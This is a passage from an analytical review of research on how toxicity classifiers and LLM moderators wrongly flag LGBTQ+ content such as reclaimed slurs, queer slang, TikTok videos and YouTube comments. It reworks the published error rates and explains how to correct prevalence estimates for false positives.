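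Even so, the annotators were more likely to find in-group posts harmful when the author used the slur for someone else or for a group. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted a slur, recalled hearing one, discussed the word or spoke up against it, though they were less certain about these cases.

The two annotators agreed on 83% of sentences with an in-group author and 69.5% with an out-group author. The published kappas, 0.80 and 0.60, suggest far more agreement than in IYKYK, but they are too high to be ordinary kappas. With three possible answers ("harmful", "not harmful" and "uncertain"), the highest possible kappa at 83% agreement is about 0.75. The researchers may have given partial credit for answers that were close. They also removed 88 sentences that one annotator marked "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so the models were tested on an easier set than a platform would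 have to moderate.

### How five models did

Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective, Detoxify and three older LLMs: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 13B and Mistral 7B. They gave the LLMs three kinds of prompt. The first contained the annotators' definition of harm, an explanation of in-group and out-group, and the post. The second added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post." The third also included four worked examples, each with an author, a post, a score and the reasoning for the score. In one example, a trans person recalls a customer who refused to pay for coffee because of who served it, and the reasoning given is that recounting the insult is not harmful.

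The paper reports precision and recall, which can be converted into approximate false positive rates with Chouldechova's equation. The table's last column covers 464 posts that both annotators thought clearly came from an in-group author, for instance because the author said "us".

| LLM and prompt | Harmful posts caught, all in-group | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged, all in-group | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged, clearly in-group |
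|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, basic | 97% | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5, author and examples | 90% | 37% | 22% |
| LLaMA 2, basic | 90% | 70% | 45% |
| LLaMA 2, author and examples | 78% | 21% | 15% |
| Mistral, basic | 65% | 38% | 28% |
| Mistral, author and examples | 28% | 11% | 5% |

These are rough estimates from rounded figures. For GPT-3.5 with the basic prompt, the two rates imply more wrongful flags on the remaining posts than there were acceptable posts to flag, so at least one published figure must be slightly inaccurate. Even so, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 flagged most of the acceptable in-group posts when given the basic prompt, even though most of the criteria in that prompt applied only to outsiders.

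Dorn and colleagues emphasise that all the models did worst on the clearly in-group posts, where none had an F1 above 0.24. These low scores are due more to how few of the posts were harmful than to the models themselves. Every published recall figure for these posts is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were harmful. LLaMA 2 with worked examples caught 11 of the 15 and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 449, but its F1 was only 0.23.

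The LLMs had somewhat lower false positive rates on the clearly in-group posts than on in-group posts as a whole. They may have made some use of words like "us", or these posts may have been milder. With basic prompts, the LLMs still wrongly flagged 28% to 59% of them. By the same method, Detoxify wrongly flagged about 48% and Perspective about 18%, so Perspective had a lower rate than all three LLMs with a basic prompt.

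### Telling the model who wrote the post

Telling the LLMs that a post's author was in-group had little effect on how they treated the post. GPT-3.5's F1 rose from about 0.30 to 0.39, Mistral's hardly changed, and LLaMA 2 wrongly flagged slightly more posts, about 77% instead of 70%. Telling them that the author was an outsider had more effect. GPT-3.5 then caught 80% of the harmful posts instead of 64%, and LLaMA 2 caught 80% instead of 54%.

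Worked examples helped more, raising F1 on all in-group posts to 0.47 for GPT-3.5 and 0.53 for LLaMA 2, the best result in the study. Mistral's F1 fell to 0.30 because it flagged so few posts that it missed most of the harmful ones. Six in ten of LLaMA 2's flags on in-group posts were still wrong.

LLaMA 2 caught 81% of harmful out-group posts, but it also flagged nearly nine in ten of the acceptable ones, which would include outsiders quoting or condemning a slur. It seems to have learned from the examples to treat outsiders' use of these words as harmful, largely regardless of what the posts said. Its F1 on these posts was 0.81, lower than the 0.90 that a program flagging every out-group post would have scored.

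GPT-3.5 flagged fewer posts from both groups when given worked examples. Its wrongful flags on in-group posts fell by more than half, but the share of harmful out-group posts it caught also fell, from 80% to 53%.

The words themselves also affected the scores too much. With the basic prompt, which of the eight words a sentence contained explained at least 19% of the variation in each LLM's scores, but no more than 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels. The f-word, the t-word and the other slur for trans women got the highest scores. Adding the author and the examples to the prompt reduced this effect.

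All these rates come from an unusually hard test. The researchers chose only tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic, which built Detoxify's errors into the test, and models that score text similarly would also do badly. The hundreds of sentences are variations on 109 originals, so the real sample is smaller than it looks. Some variations are also unlikely, since someone who writes warmly about "queer coworkers" would not necessarily put the t-word in the same place. QueerReclaimLex shows that these models could not handle difficult cases, but it does not measure how often they would wrongly flag an ordinary queer user.

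### An audit of eight systems

Chance and Chang tested newer systems on the 300 IYKYK posts, which contain the f-word, the n-word or the b-word. They paired each of four moderation systems with a general model from the same family: OpenAI's moderation endpoint with GPT-4o, Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1, ShieldGemma with Gemma 2, and WildGuard with WildLlama, a small chatbot model. They used Perspective as a baseline, with a threshold of 0.7 on its identity attack score.

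The correct answers came from the annotators' majority vote on what kind of reclamation a post contained if its author was in-group. "Pride" and "insular" both counted as reclaimed, and "neither" counted as derogatory. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed by this standard.

The systems agreed poorly with these labels. Across all three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement. Calling every post reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time, and only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system beat that, both when given added definitions. Agreement was highest for the b-word and lowest for the n-word, where every system but one had a negative kappa in nearly every test.

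WildGuard had the worst results. It correctly flagged 111 of the roughly 123 derogatory posts, but it also flagged all of the roughly 177 reclaimed ones, so its overall accuracy was 37%.

Systems built for moderation did no better overall than general models. ShieldGemma had a higher F1 than Gemma 2, but GPT-4o did slightly better than OpenAI's moderation system, and Llama Guard 3 and Llama 3.1 were nearly tied. Perspective scored near the bottom. The chance of a post with reclaimed language staying up would therefore have depended heavily on which company's product the platform had bought.

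### Results for the f-word

The f-word results fell between those for the other two slurs. Some model families agreed with the annotators slightly more than chance and others slightly less. With only 100 f-word posts, small differences between systems could be sampling error. If 60 of those posts were reclaimed and a system wrongly flagged half of them, the 95% interval for its error rate on reclaimed posts would run from about 37% to 63%.

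Llama Guard 3 flagged posts with the f-word and the n-word at its highest rates, even when the annotators considered the use reclaimed. It nearly always assigned these posts the code for hate. It assigned each of the other codes, such as sexual content, to fewer than ten f-word posts, and the codes were similar for reclaimed and derogatory posts. This suggests that Llama Guard 3 reacted to the word itself rather than to whether the post demeaned anyone. OpenAI's endpoint also often returned high scores for posts that most annotators considered reclaimed.

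When the general models labeled an f-word post as reclaimed, their explanations tended to mention identity, relationships and the LGBTQ community. Words about sex appeared only when they explained why a post was derogatory. These models did not seem to treat every use of the f-word as sexual, whereas the services in the previous section often flagged LGBT text as sexual.

### What happens when the prompt defines reclamation?

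Chance and Chang also tested whether better instructions would help. In the basic prompt, they asked the model to decide whether the slur was reclaimed or derogatory, without defining either. In the longer prompt, they described reclaimed use as expressing pride, camaraderie or in-group identity, and derogatory use as expressing a low opinion. They also told the model to assume the author belonged to the group.

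With the definitions added, F1 rose by between 0.11 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2, ShieldGemma and OpenAI's moderation system, but fell for Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be given the definitions because their tests had no prompt to change. On f-word posts, GPT-4o changed fewer of its labels than any other model.

The researchers amended ShieldGemma's written policy to state that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the audit. The table shows the average change in the probability of a violation.

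| Posts | Reclaimed | Derogatory |
|---|---|---|
| All three slurs | −0.13 | −0.06 |
| n-word | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| b-word | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Under the new rule, ShieldGemma's scores fell for both reclaimed and derogatory posts, whereas a model that applied the rule correctly would have lowered only the reclaimed posts' scores. For the n-word, the two groups' scores fell by almost the same amount, and for the b-word, scores fell more for derogatory posts. Lowering every score has the same effect as raising the threshold, so more posts pass, whether or not they should. Passing more posts improved the model's F1 because it had been flagging too many reclaimed posts, which made up most of the dataset.

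The F1 figures overstate the benefit of the new wording. Chance and Chang calculated F1 for finding reclaimed posts, so a program that allowed all 300 posts would have scored 0.74, well above ShieldGemma's 0.64. With the new wording, a platform would wrongly remove fewer reclaimed posts but miss more abuse.

The f-word may be a partial exception. Across all three slurs, scores fell by 0.07 more for reclaimed posts than for derogatory ones, and neither the n-word nor the b-word accounts for that difference, so it probably comes from the f-word posts. The added statement may have helped ShieldGemma tell the two uses of that word apart. The effect would still be limited, because a drop of 0.13 changes the verdict only for posts that originally scored between 0.50 and 0.63.

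The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their judgments. With the longer prompt, the models repeated its wording for all three slurs, and even used words from the definition of reclaimed use to explain why a post was derogatory. Without the definitions, they more often cited details of the post, such as emojis and hashtags. A human reviewer could easily mistake the new explanations for careful reasoning because they cite the policy's criteria.

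Results were mixed on a harder task, which was to classify the slur's use into one of eight contexts, such as quotation, sarcasm or discussion of the word. Definitions raised Gemma 2's accuracy from 25% to 41% and GPT-4o's from 35% to 40%. WildLlama's fell from 28% to 5%, less than half the accuracy of random guessing, because it began choosing from only three of the eight contexts.

### How fair was the test?

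The labels are based on the assumption that the author is in-group, but the basic prompt does not mention this, and neither Llama Guard 3 nor WildGuard received any information about the author. The IYKYK annotators were much more willing to report these posts when they imagined an outsider as the author, so a system that treated the author as an outsider could give a defensible answer and still be marked wrong. The longer prompt added both the assumption and the definitions, so it is unclear from this experiment which of them caused the improvements.

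The audit would probably count a post that expresses neither pride nor camaraderie as derogatory, even if it insults no one. Several of the f-word posts are about cigarettes, and others may quote a slur or discuss it. A model that correctly saw no insult in such a post would then lose a point.

A kappa of 0.30 is difficult to interpret without a human score for comparison. Chance and Chang acknowledge that people find the task hard, but they don't give such a score. The annotators hardly agreed on the type of reclamation in f-word posts, with an alpha of 0.07. If they agreed no better once pride and insular uses were merged, the votes of a seventh community member would correlate with the average of the other six at only about 0.15. Some of the systems may have matched the majority about as well as an individual annotator would have.

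Treating Llama Guard 3's "unsafe" label as "derogatory" is mostly reasonable because the model almost always gave hate as the reason for flagging a post, though it could in principle have flagged one for sexual content while recognising that the slur was friendly. The reason also matters less than the flag to someone whose post is removed. Treating a general model's "derogatory" label as "unsafe" is more of a problem, because that label is not a judgement that a platform should remove the post.

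WildGuard's 100% rate shows that a platform should not use it to moderate posts with slurs, but it doesn't show that WildGuard fails at its intended job of checking chatbot conversations. Chance and Chang included it because companies increasingly reuse such models outside their original setting.

The results for OpenAI's moderation system are harder to assess because the paper describes the system inconsistently. In one place, it says the system returns scores for fixed categories, which matches OpenAI's documentation. In another, it says the system answers prompts with a label and an explanation. The moderation endpoint does not answer prompts, so another model may have produced the answers reported under its name. The scores for hate and harassment are more trustworthy than the prompted results.

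About a third of the f-word posts come from DynaHate, a dataset of examples people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, so they are probably harder to classify than typical posts. The systems tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the audit doesn't measure how well current models would do.

A current model would still encounter posts whose text does not reveal whether the author is LGBTQ+. Entrants to a 2026 contest on reclaimed slurs tried to supply this missing information. For example, the system in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) estimated it from a tweet and the user's bio.

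### Slang without slurs

Most queer slang contains no slur, but models can still misread it. For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected sentences from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles, covering more than 500 slang terms. They judged all 3,405 sentences in the published dataset harmless. Thirty-three volunteers then checked a sample, and their judgments of harm agreed fairly well with the main annotator's.

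Because every sentence is supposed to be harmless, the share a model flags is its false positive rate. Veloso and colleagues tested two small classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. The first, a filter that developers used to clean the Dolma training dataset, flagged 7.8% of the sentences. The second, a version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen to detect indirect hate, flagged 31.2%.

Sentences with reclaimed slurs got the highest toxicity scores, but some other terms scored just as high. Many were drag terms, such as "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly) and even "drag family". Another, an adjective formed from the c-word, is high praise in drag slang, especially for a feminine look. The researchers suspect that the classifiers scored it by its ordinary, misogynistic meaning. Much drag slang comes from Black and Latine communities, so errors on these terms particularly affect queer people of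 colour.

The researchers also made a balanced test set of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The false positive rates in the last column are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma filter | 29% | 6% |
| Detoxify | 55% | 13% |
| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 55% | 12% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 80% | 31% |

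HateBERT has the highest F1, 0.76, but also wrongly flags the most harmless speech. The Dolma filter wrongly flags little harmless speech but misses 71% of the abuse. Detoxify wrongly flags 13% of harmless speech, far less than the roughly two-thirds of acceptable in-group posts it wrongly flagged in QueerReclaimLex. The difference is partly because slang is easier to classify than slurs, and partly because Dorn and colleagues had picked tweets that Detoxify scored as toxic.

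One likely cause of these errors is that models were trained on too little of this language. Veloso and colleagues measured how well small language models, with up to a billion parameters, predicted the sentences. The models did worst on drag and non-binary slang, and worse on slang from Black and Latine communities than on slang with no particular ethnic origin. Larger versions predicted all of it better, which is some reason to expect that today's much larger models misread it less often.

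To sort their raw material, the researchers tested two newer LLMs, o4-mini and GPT-5 Mini, and chose GPT-5 Mini to decide whether a word such as "read" or "mother" had its queer meaning in a given sentence. It did fairly well overall, with an F1 of 0.78 against human labels, but was unreliable on 23% of the terms, where its F1 fell below 0.7. The researchers then built the dataset mostly from sentences that GPT-5 Mini had recognised as queer slang. Sentences whose slang it missed rarely got in, so tests on this dataset may underestimate how often models misread queer slang.

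## What changes when the data are videos and their comments?

Most tests so far used text that a model could process in full. A video must first be converted into a transcript, still frames or a sound file, and a comment on it often responds to something missing from the model's input. In both cases, the model may lack the detail that shows a post is friendly.

### What reaches the model

| Part | What the model may receive | What can go missing |
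|---|---|---|
| Title, description, hashtags | The text as written | The meaning of coded words |
| Speech | An automatic transcript | Misheard words, tone, changes of speaker |
| On-screen text | Words that software reads from the picture | Captions in small or unusual lettering |
| Picture | Eight or sixteen still frames | Gestures and brief shots |
| Sound | The audio track, often in short clips | Laughter or music, if the model ignores it |
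| Comment | The text alone | The comment it answers, and the video itself |

Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, tested how much the choice of input matters. They gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the same videos in up to nine forms, from the caption alone to the original file, with the same instructions. They used 603 German TikTok news videos, 400 BitChute videos (half of them hateful) and 650 sitcom clips (half of them sarcastic). None of the labels concerned LGBTQ+ people.

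No form of input was best overall. On seven features that depend mainly on words, three models did better when given text extracted from the news videos (a transcript plus on-screen text) and three did better with the videos themselves. Macro-F1 scores (F1 averaged over the categories) ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 with text and from 0.70 to 0.77 with video. An error rate for a video model therefore means little unless the researchers also report what input they gave it.

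The best input also depended on the target of the hate. All six models were best at recognising whether a BitChute video concerned Black people when they had the extracted text. Five of the six were best at recognising whether it concerned Jewish people when they had one of the video inputs. Either kind of input could be more useful for LGBTQ+ content, since a creator may talk about her girlfriend with nothing in the picture to show it, or hang a pride flag behind her and never mention it.

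When Pipal and colleagues gave the model both the text and the video, the median change in macro-F1 from the better single input was almost exactly zero. But the two inputs led to different mistakes, and picking the right answer whenever either one produced it would have raised macro-F1 by a median of 0.07.

### Misheard words and missing voices

A transcript's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. With recommended prompts, the six models had median rates of 5% to 11% on the English sitcom clips. On the German news clips, the rates were 37% to 77% against a transcript from Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition system. Even at 5%, a hundred-word video has about five errors, and a single error on "not" or an identity term can change the meaning.

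A correct transcript can also mislead a model. TikTok users often reply to a hostile video with a "stitch", which plays part of the original before their response, or a "duet", which plays both side by side. Leitner, Morstatter and colleagues (2025) note in *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* that their transcripts did not mark when the speaker changed. If a man says that trans women are dangerous and a trans woman then rebuts his claim, the model receives one block of text that seems to come from one person.

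The transcript also leaves out tone, such as the laughter of the trans woman in the first section who reads out an insult. A model that accepts sound could in principle detect her laughter. When Pipal and colleagues removed the soundtrack, macro-F1 for detecting hate fell by 0.10 to 0.21 in every model, and macro-F1 for sarcasm fell by 0.07 to 0.16 in three of them. However, the models had no transcript in this test, so they lost the spoken words too. The drop shows that the models used the sound, but not that they used tone.

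One result suggests that a model can transcribe speech well but miss almost everything else in the audio. Two of the models, both from Google's Gemma 4 family, transcribed English well. When asked directly whether a clip contained music, they answered yes for only 0% to 2% of the clips, although human coders had found music in 72% of the full videos. Such a model might transcribe an insult correctly but miss the laughter that accompanies it.

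Still frames have a similar weakness. Sixteen frames from a two-minute video are more than seven seconds apart, so a caption such as "reading my hate mail" could appear and disappear between them. Using 32 frames hardly changed the results on news videos, but these tend to repeat the same information in the voice-over, the headline and the footage, whereas a joke may depend on a single glance at the camera.

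### Coded spellings and borrowed hashtags

People change their words when they expect a filter. Leitner and colleagues found that TikTok often returned no results for explicit slurs against trans people, while many anti-trans hashtags relied on euphemisms and abbreviations, such as "#ywnbaw" for "You will never be a woman". Another, "#savethetomboys", sounds harmless to anyone who doesn't know that it targets trans men. A hashtag can also have an innocent meaning, as "#groomer" does on videos about dogs.

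LGBTQ+ creators may use the same trick for the opposite reason. Suppose a woman writes "le$bian" because she thinks the platform restricts videos with the ordinary spelling. A researcher who searches for "lesbian" will miss her video. A small classifier may not recognise the word, or may have learned that disguised spellings signal abuse, because abusers use them too. If she pronounces the dollar sign as a joke, the transcript may contain nonsense. A large model has probably seen the best-known spellings in its training data, but people invent new ones when the old ones stop working. Leitner and colleagues studied the hostile codes but did not measure how their model handled friendly ones.

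Their sample does show that hashtags are a poor guide to a video's stance. They drew 300 videos for hand labelling: 100 with only pro-trans hashtags, 100 with only anti-trans hashtags and 100 with both. Two hundred of the videos carried an anti-trans hashtag, but the annotators judged only 52 of the 300 to be anti-trans. Some supporters of trans people presumably use anti-trans hashtags to answer the people who follow those hashtags, and a model that treats such a hashtag as evidence of abuse would wrongly flag their replies.

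### The TikTok study of anti-trans networks

Leitner and colleagues wanted to map how pro-trans and anti-trans users interact. They collected 59,860 videos through 41 anti-trans and 26 pro-trans hashtags and classified them with LLaMA 3. They considered raw video too costly to process, so they gave the model each video's Whisper transcript followed by its written description. They could not download 31.7% of the videos, but kept many of these and used only their descriptions.

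The model had to label the text "pro-trans", "anti-trans" or "neutral", which here meant unrelated to trans issues. In the simplest version, it received only the text and the question. In the second, software also gave it up to three similar examples that people had already labelled. In the third, the software could add definitions from the researchers' taxonomy as well. The taxonomy divides pro-trans content into three classes, such as celebration of trans life, and anti-trans content into six, based on its target or source.

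Two trans or non-binary annotators from the research team supplied the correct answers. One labelled all 300 videos, and the other labelled 50 of them as a check. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.64. The last row of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

| | LLaMA 3 alone | With examples | With examples and taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-trans videos recognised (of 160) | 28% | 58% | 76% |
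| Anti-trans videos recognised (of 52) | 62% | 58% | 67% |
| Neutral videos recognised (of 88) | 74% | 68% | 51% |
| Other videos wrongly labelled anti-trans (of 248) | 17% | 19% | 24% |

On its own, LLaMA 3 labelled more than half of the sample "neutral", although fewer than a third of the videos were. It recognised only 38% of the videos that celebrated trans life. Many of these simply show a trans person who mentions being trans while enjoying a hobby, and the model apparently classified them by the hobby. This is a serious error for a researcher counting supportive videos, but it would not get a video removed, since a platform has no reason to act on a neutral one.

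The unaided model also missed 46% of the videos that targeted trans women and 47% of those that targeted trans men. With the examples and the taxonomy, it missed 32% and 35%. Three of the other anti-trans classes each made up 2% or less of the sample, so their rates depend on only a few videos.

The last row matters most for wrongful flags. The additions helped the model recognise supportive videos, but they also made it more likely to wrongly label a video anti-trans. The published figures allow only a range for each error rate. LLaMA 3 alone labelled between 12% and 17% of the pro-trans videos as anti-trans, and the full version labelled between 10% and 18%, so there is no clear change. For neutral videos, the share rose from between 18% and 26% to between 35% and 49%. Leitner and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "#protectthechildren" may be responsible, because both anti-trans campaigners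 and campaigners against child abuse use them.

The improvement may also look larger than it was. The test included all 300 labelled videos, and the paper does not describe a separate set of examples. If the software drew the examples from the same 300, it may sometimes have shown the model a test video with its correct label.

The researchers then ran the full version on the users in their networks. Anti-trans users outnumbered pro-trans users by about 5 to 1 among those linked by tags and replies, and by 2.5 to 1 among those linked by duets and stitches. These ratios are doubtful, because only 37% of the model's anti-trans labels were right in the hand-labelled sample. In that sample, the model labelled about seven videos anti-trans for every ten it labelled pro-trans, while the annotators labelled about three. The error probably inflated the published ratios, but halving them wouldn't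 reliably correct them, because the networks have a different mix of users.

### Comments without their thread

Comments are already text, but they can still be hard to moderate because their meaning can depend on the video and on earlier comments. Suppose someone writes "This makes me sick" under a wedding video by two women, and another viewer replies, "No, you make me sick. Go away." The reply defends the couple, but it looks like plain hostility without the first comment. The first comment, in turn, would be inoffensive under a video about food poisoning.

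*Hope vs. Hate* used LLMs for both the videos and the comments. It started with 333,032 videos from the YouTube channels of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC. GPT-4o mini read each title and description and kept 5,435 videos as relevant to LGBTQ+ people. GPT-4o, which was more accurate but more expensive, then cut these to 3,161. The researchers checked 300 of those by hand and found only two that did not belong. They report no similar check on the rejected videos, so it is unclear how many relevant ones the models rejected, especially where neither the title nor the description mentioned the subject.

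The 3,161 videos had 1,419,047 comments. The prompt for each comment contained only the comment, without a title, the parent comment or a description of the video. The model had to classify the comment's stance towards the LGBTQ+ community as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant. The researchers had paid three people to rate each of 3,750 comments, and they set aside 250 comments to test the models. The table gives F1 for each class.

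| Class | Llama 3 8B, no extra training | Mistral 7B, no extra training | Llama 3 8B, trained on the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Negative | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Irrelevant | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.93 |

The models were much better at detecting support than hostility, and training on the ratings helped most with hostility. The paper does not report how often the models labeled supportive comments as negative, which would be the closest measure here of wrongful flagging.

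Its examples show the opposite error, in which the trained model read hostile comments as supportive. The model labelled as positive a comment that wished "power and respect" to "biologically female athletes", which sounds kind unless the reader knows the subject is trans women in sport. It also labelled as supportive a sarcastic comment that compared LGBTQ+ rights to bestiality. The video's title might have helped with the first comment, but the researchers did not compare the model's results with and without the thread, so the effect of leaving it out is unknown.

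They then used the trained model to label 50,000 new comments from each channel. It labeled 24.2% of the Fox News comments negative, 17.2% of CNN's and 9.4% of MSNBC's. The published margins of error are about 0.05 percentage points, which is too narrow, since sampling error alone is nearly 0.4 points for the Fox News figure. The margins also leave out the classifier's mistakes, which are probably much larger. The gap between Fox News and MSNBC is wide enough that their order may well be right, provided the model does not make many more mistakes on one channel's comments than on the other's.

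### How YouTube comment datasets label support

An auditor who wants to know how often a model flags supportive comments needs a dataset that marks them as supportive. *Hope vs. Hate* briefly describes several sets of YouTube comments built by Chakravarthi and colleagues. For one of them, HopeEDI, labellers marked almost 60,000 comments in several languages as hope speech or not. Hope speech includes support for LGBTQ+ people but also covers many other topics, so an auditor would first have to pick out the relevant comments. For a contest in 2022, Chakravarthi and colleagues used a different set, with labels for homophobic and transphobic comments. These labels help measure how much abuse a model misses. But if all other comments share one label, an auditor can't tell a supportive message to a gay teenager from a remark about the camera work, and so can't measure the error rate for supportive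 speech separately.

The ratings in *Hope vs. Hate* solve this problem because "positive" is a separate class. The guidelines count a comment as positive if it calls for equal rights, shows sympathy or condemns anti-LGBTQ+ violence, as in "Homophobes need to be stopped." Support expressed mockingly does not count. The training data contain 824 comments that most raters called positive. If an auditor ran them through a moderation model, the share it flagged would be its false positive rate for supportive comments, with a margin of error of about two percentage points if the rate were 10%. These comments would be harder to classify than average, because the researchers added ones that their earlier models were unsure about.

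### Do models treat queer bodies and affection as sexual?

Text moderation services often labeled LGBT text as sexual, and image models might make the same mistake with a drag performance, a trans man's bare chest or two women kissing. Participants in *Queering the Audits* thought they do. Four members of the Queer in AI workshop spent thirty minutes on an imagined system that removes "sexually explicit" images. They argued that such systems build in assumptions about which bodies are acceptable and therefore remove more content from drag performers, trans creators and queer sex workers. Their most important question was who had defined "sexually explicit", because creators who cannot see the definition cannot contest a removal or know what to avoid.

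This exercise produced a hypothesis rather than an error rate, because the participants had no model to test. The organisers present the workshop as a proof of concept. One of the works they cite for the claim about removals, *Stereotypes and Smut* (2023), instead studied image generators, counting how often the generated pictures contained nudity when the prompt named different identities. Those counts give some evidence about the images that models learn from, but not about what platforms remove.

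*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three nudity classifiers on artistic nudes and found that they could not reliably distinguish art from pornography by the image alone, even after further training. Their performance also differed with the gender of the person shown. A filter whose performance varies by gender could easily treat trans bodies inconsistently, but the study did not test this.

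*Training-Free and Interpretable Hateful Video Detection via Multi-stage Adversarial Reasoning* lists high false positive rates among the known problems of multimodal LLMs, which accept pictures or video as well as text. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) provides data for estimating such rates. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 videos with test accounts in France, Italy and Sweden, and native speakers labelled 300 of them as harmful or not under thirteen categories based on TikTok's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed best of the four models they tried. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

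| What Gemini received | Harmful videos caught | Acceptable videos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption and transcript | 34% | about 19% |
| Caption, transcript and eight frames | 52% | about 13% |
| The video file | 58% | about 21% |

Adding frames reduced both wrongful flags and missed harm, so a moderator who relies on transcripts to save money may make more of both errors. The labels were also uncertain, as two annotators agreed on 80% of the videos before discussing them, with a kappa of 0.54. Gemini's best kappa against the final labels was 0.42.

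Saffari and Pierri then had Gemini judge 5,108 more videos in both visual formats. It flagged 133 as sexually suggestive only when it had the video file and 95 only when it had the frames, so its verdict on these 228 videos depended on the format alone. Nobody labelled the videos by hand, so it is unclear which verdicts were right. Gemini also refused to judge about 1% of the videos, and refusals were most common among results of searches for nudity. If drag or queer dance videos triggered refusals more often, a study that dropped refused videos would not record this as an error. The audit gives no separate results for LGBTQ+ content. Researchers could get them by showing a model matched clips of a straight couple and a gay couple kissing in the same way.

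The closest thing to a measured error rate on LGBTQ+ images comes from memes. The PrideMM dataset (*MemeCLIP*, 2024) has 5,063 images that contain text and relate to the LGBTQ+ movement, each labelled as hateful or not. *Learn Before You Judge* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used it to test two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, before and after training on hateful memes.

They report accuracy and two kinds of averaged F1, but not wrongful flags. Together, though, the three scores nearly determine the errors. The scores are consistent with a test set of 507 memes, with 247 in one class and 260 in the other. The last two columns of the table assume that the smaller class is the hateful one.

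| Model | Accuracy | Hateful memes caught | Other memes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, no extra training | 65% | 51% | 22% |
| 7B, no extra training | 58% | 21% | 6% |
| 7B, best training method | 80% | about 81% | about 20% |

The published scores are consistent with hateful memes being either the smaller or the larger class. If they were the smaller class, training raised the larger model's accuracy by 22 points but more than tripled its wrongful flags, and the untrained model had flagged very few memes of either kind. If they were the larger class, the untrained model wrongly flagged 79% of the other memes, and training greatly improved accuracy and greatly reduced wrongful flags.

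### How wrongful flags create a false finding

Suppose a sociologist compares comments under LGBTQ+ videos with comments under other videos, and 10% of the comments in each set are abusive. Her model catches 80% of the abuse in each set. It clears 98% of the acceptable comments on the other videos but only 90% of those on LGBTQ+ videos, where people joke with reclaimed slurs.

| Per 10,000 comments | LGBTQ+ videos | Other videos |
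|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive comments flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 900 | 180 |
| Reported abuse | 1,700 (17%) | 980 (9.8%) |

She would report that LGBTQ+ videos attract nearly twice as much abuse, even though the true rates are the same. More than half of the comments counted as abuse on the LGBTQ+ videos would be acceptable speech.

She can correct this if she knows two properties of the model. Sensitivity is the share of abuse that it catches, which is the same as recall. Specificity is the share of acceptable comments that it clears, which is 1 minus the false positive rate. If *p* is the true share of abuse, the measured rate is:

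measured rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the LGBTQ+ videos, this is (0.17 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.70, or 10%. For the others, it is 0.078 ÷ 0.78, also 10%.

The correction works only if she measures both properties separately for each set of videos. If she had tested the model only on the other videos and assumed that its 98% specificity also applied to LGBTQ+ videos, her corrected figure for LGBTQ+ videos would have been 19%, further from the truth than the raw 17%.

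She also needs enough hand-labelled comments, because collecting even another million unlabelled ones would not reduce the uncertainty about specificity. If she estimated the 90% specificity from 100 acceptable comments, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 2% to 17%. With 1,000 acceptable comments, the range for the corrected rate narrows to about 7% to 12%.

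Errors of this size are common in practice. Pipal and colleagues compared 496 model estimates of how often a feature appeared in their videos with human counts for the same videos. The estimates were off by more than 10 percentage points in 59% of cases. When they kept only the most accurate practical input for each model and task, 45% were still that far off.

Saffari and Pierri corrected their TikTok figures in a different way, by multiplying the measured rate by precision and dividing by recall. This is correct for the sample in which the researcher measured precision, but precision changes with how common abuse is. In the example, precision on LGBTQ+ videos is 47%, and the method correctly adjusts the measured rate from 17% to 10%. If abuse then doubled to 20%, the measured rate would be 24%. Correcting it with the old precision would give 14%, while the formula with sensitivity and specificity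 would still give the true 20%.

Neither method is reliable when the validation sample is small. For French accounts with a stated age of 40, Saffari and Pierri's correction raised the share of harmful videos from about a third to 49%. The other formula, applied to the same French validation data, gives an absurd figure of more than 95%. The French sample seems to have contained only about 18 harmful videos, of which Gemini caught six, and Gemini's false positive rate of about 8% came from six wrongful flags. With so few errors, one or two different verdicts would move either corrected figure by many percentage points.

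## Do LGBTQ+ users lose more posts and accounts on real platforms?

Some LGBTQ+ users probably do, but nobody outside the companies can say how much greater their risk is. In a 2021 study, transgender people reported more removals than most other users. Journalists and campaigners have since documented many cases in which Meta suspended LGBTQ+ accounts and later restored them. Platforms are best placed to compare groups, but the figures they publish don't include that comparison.

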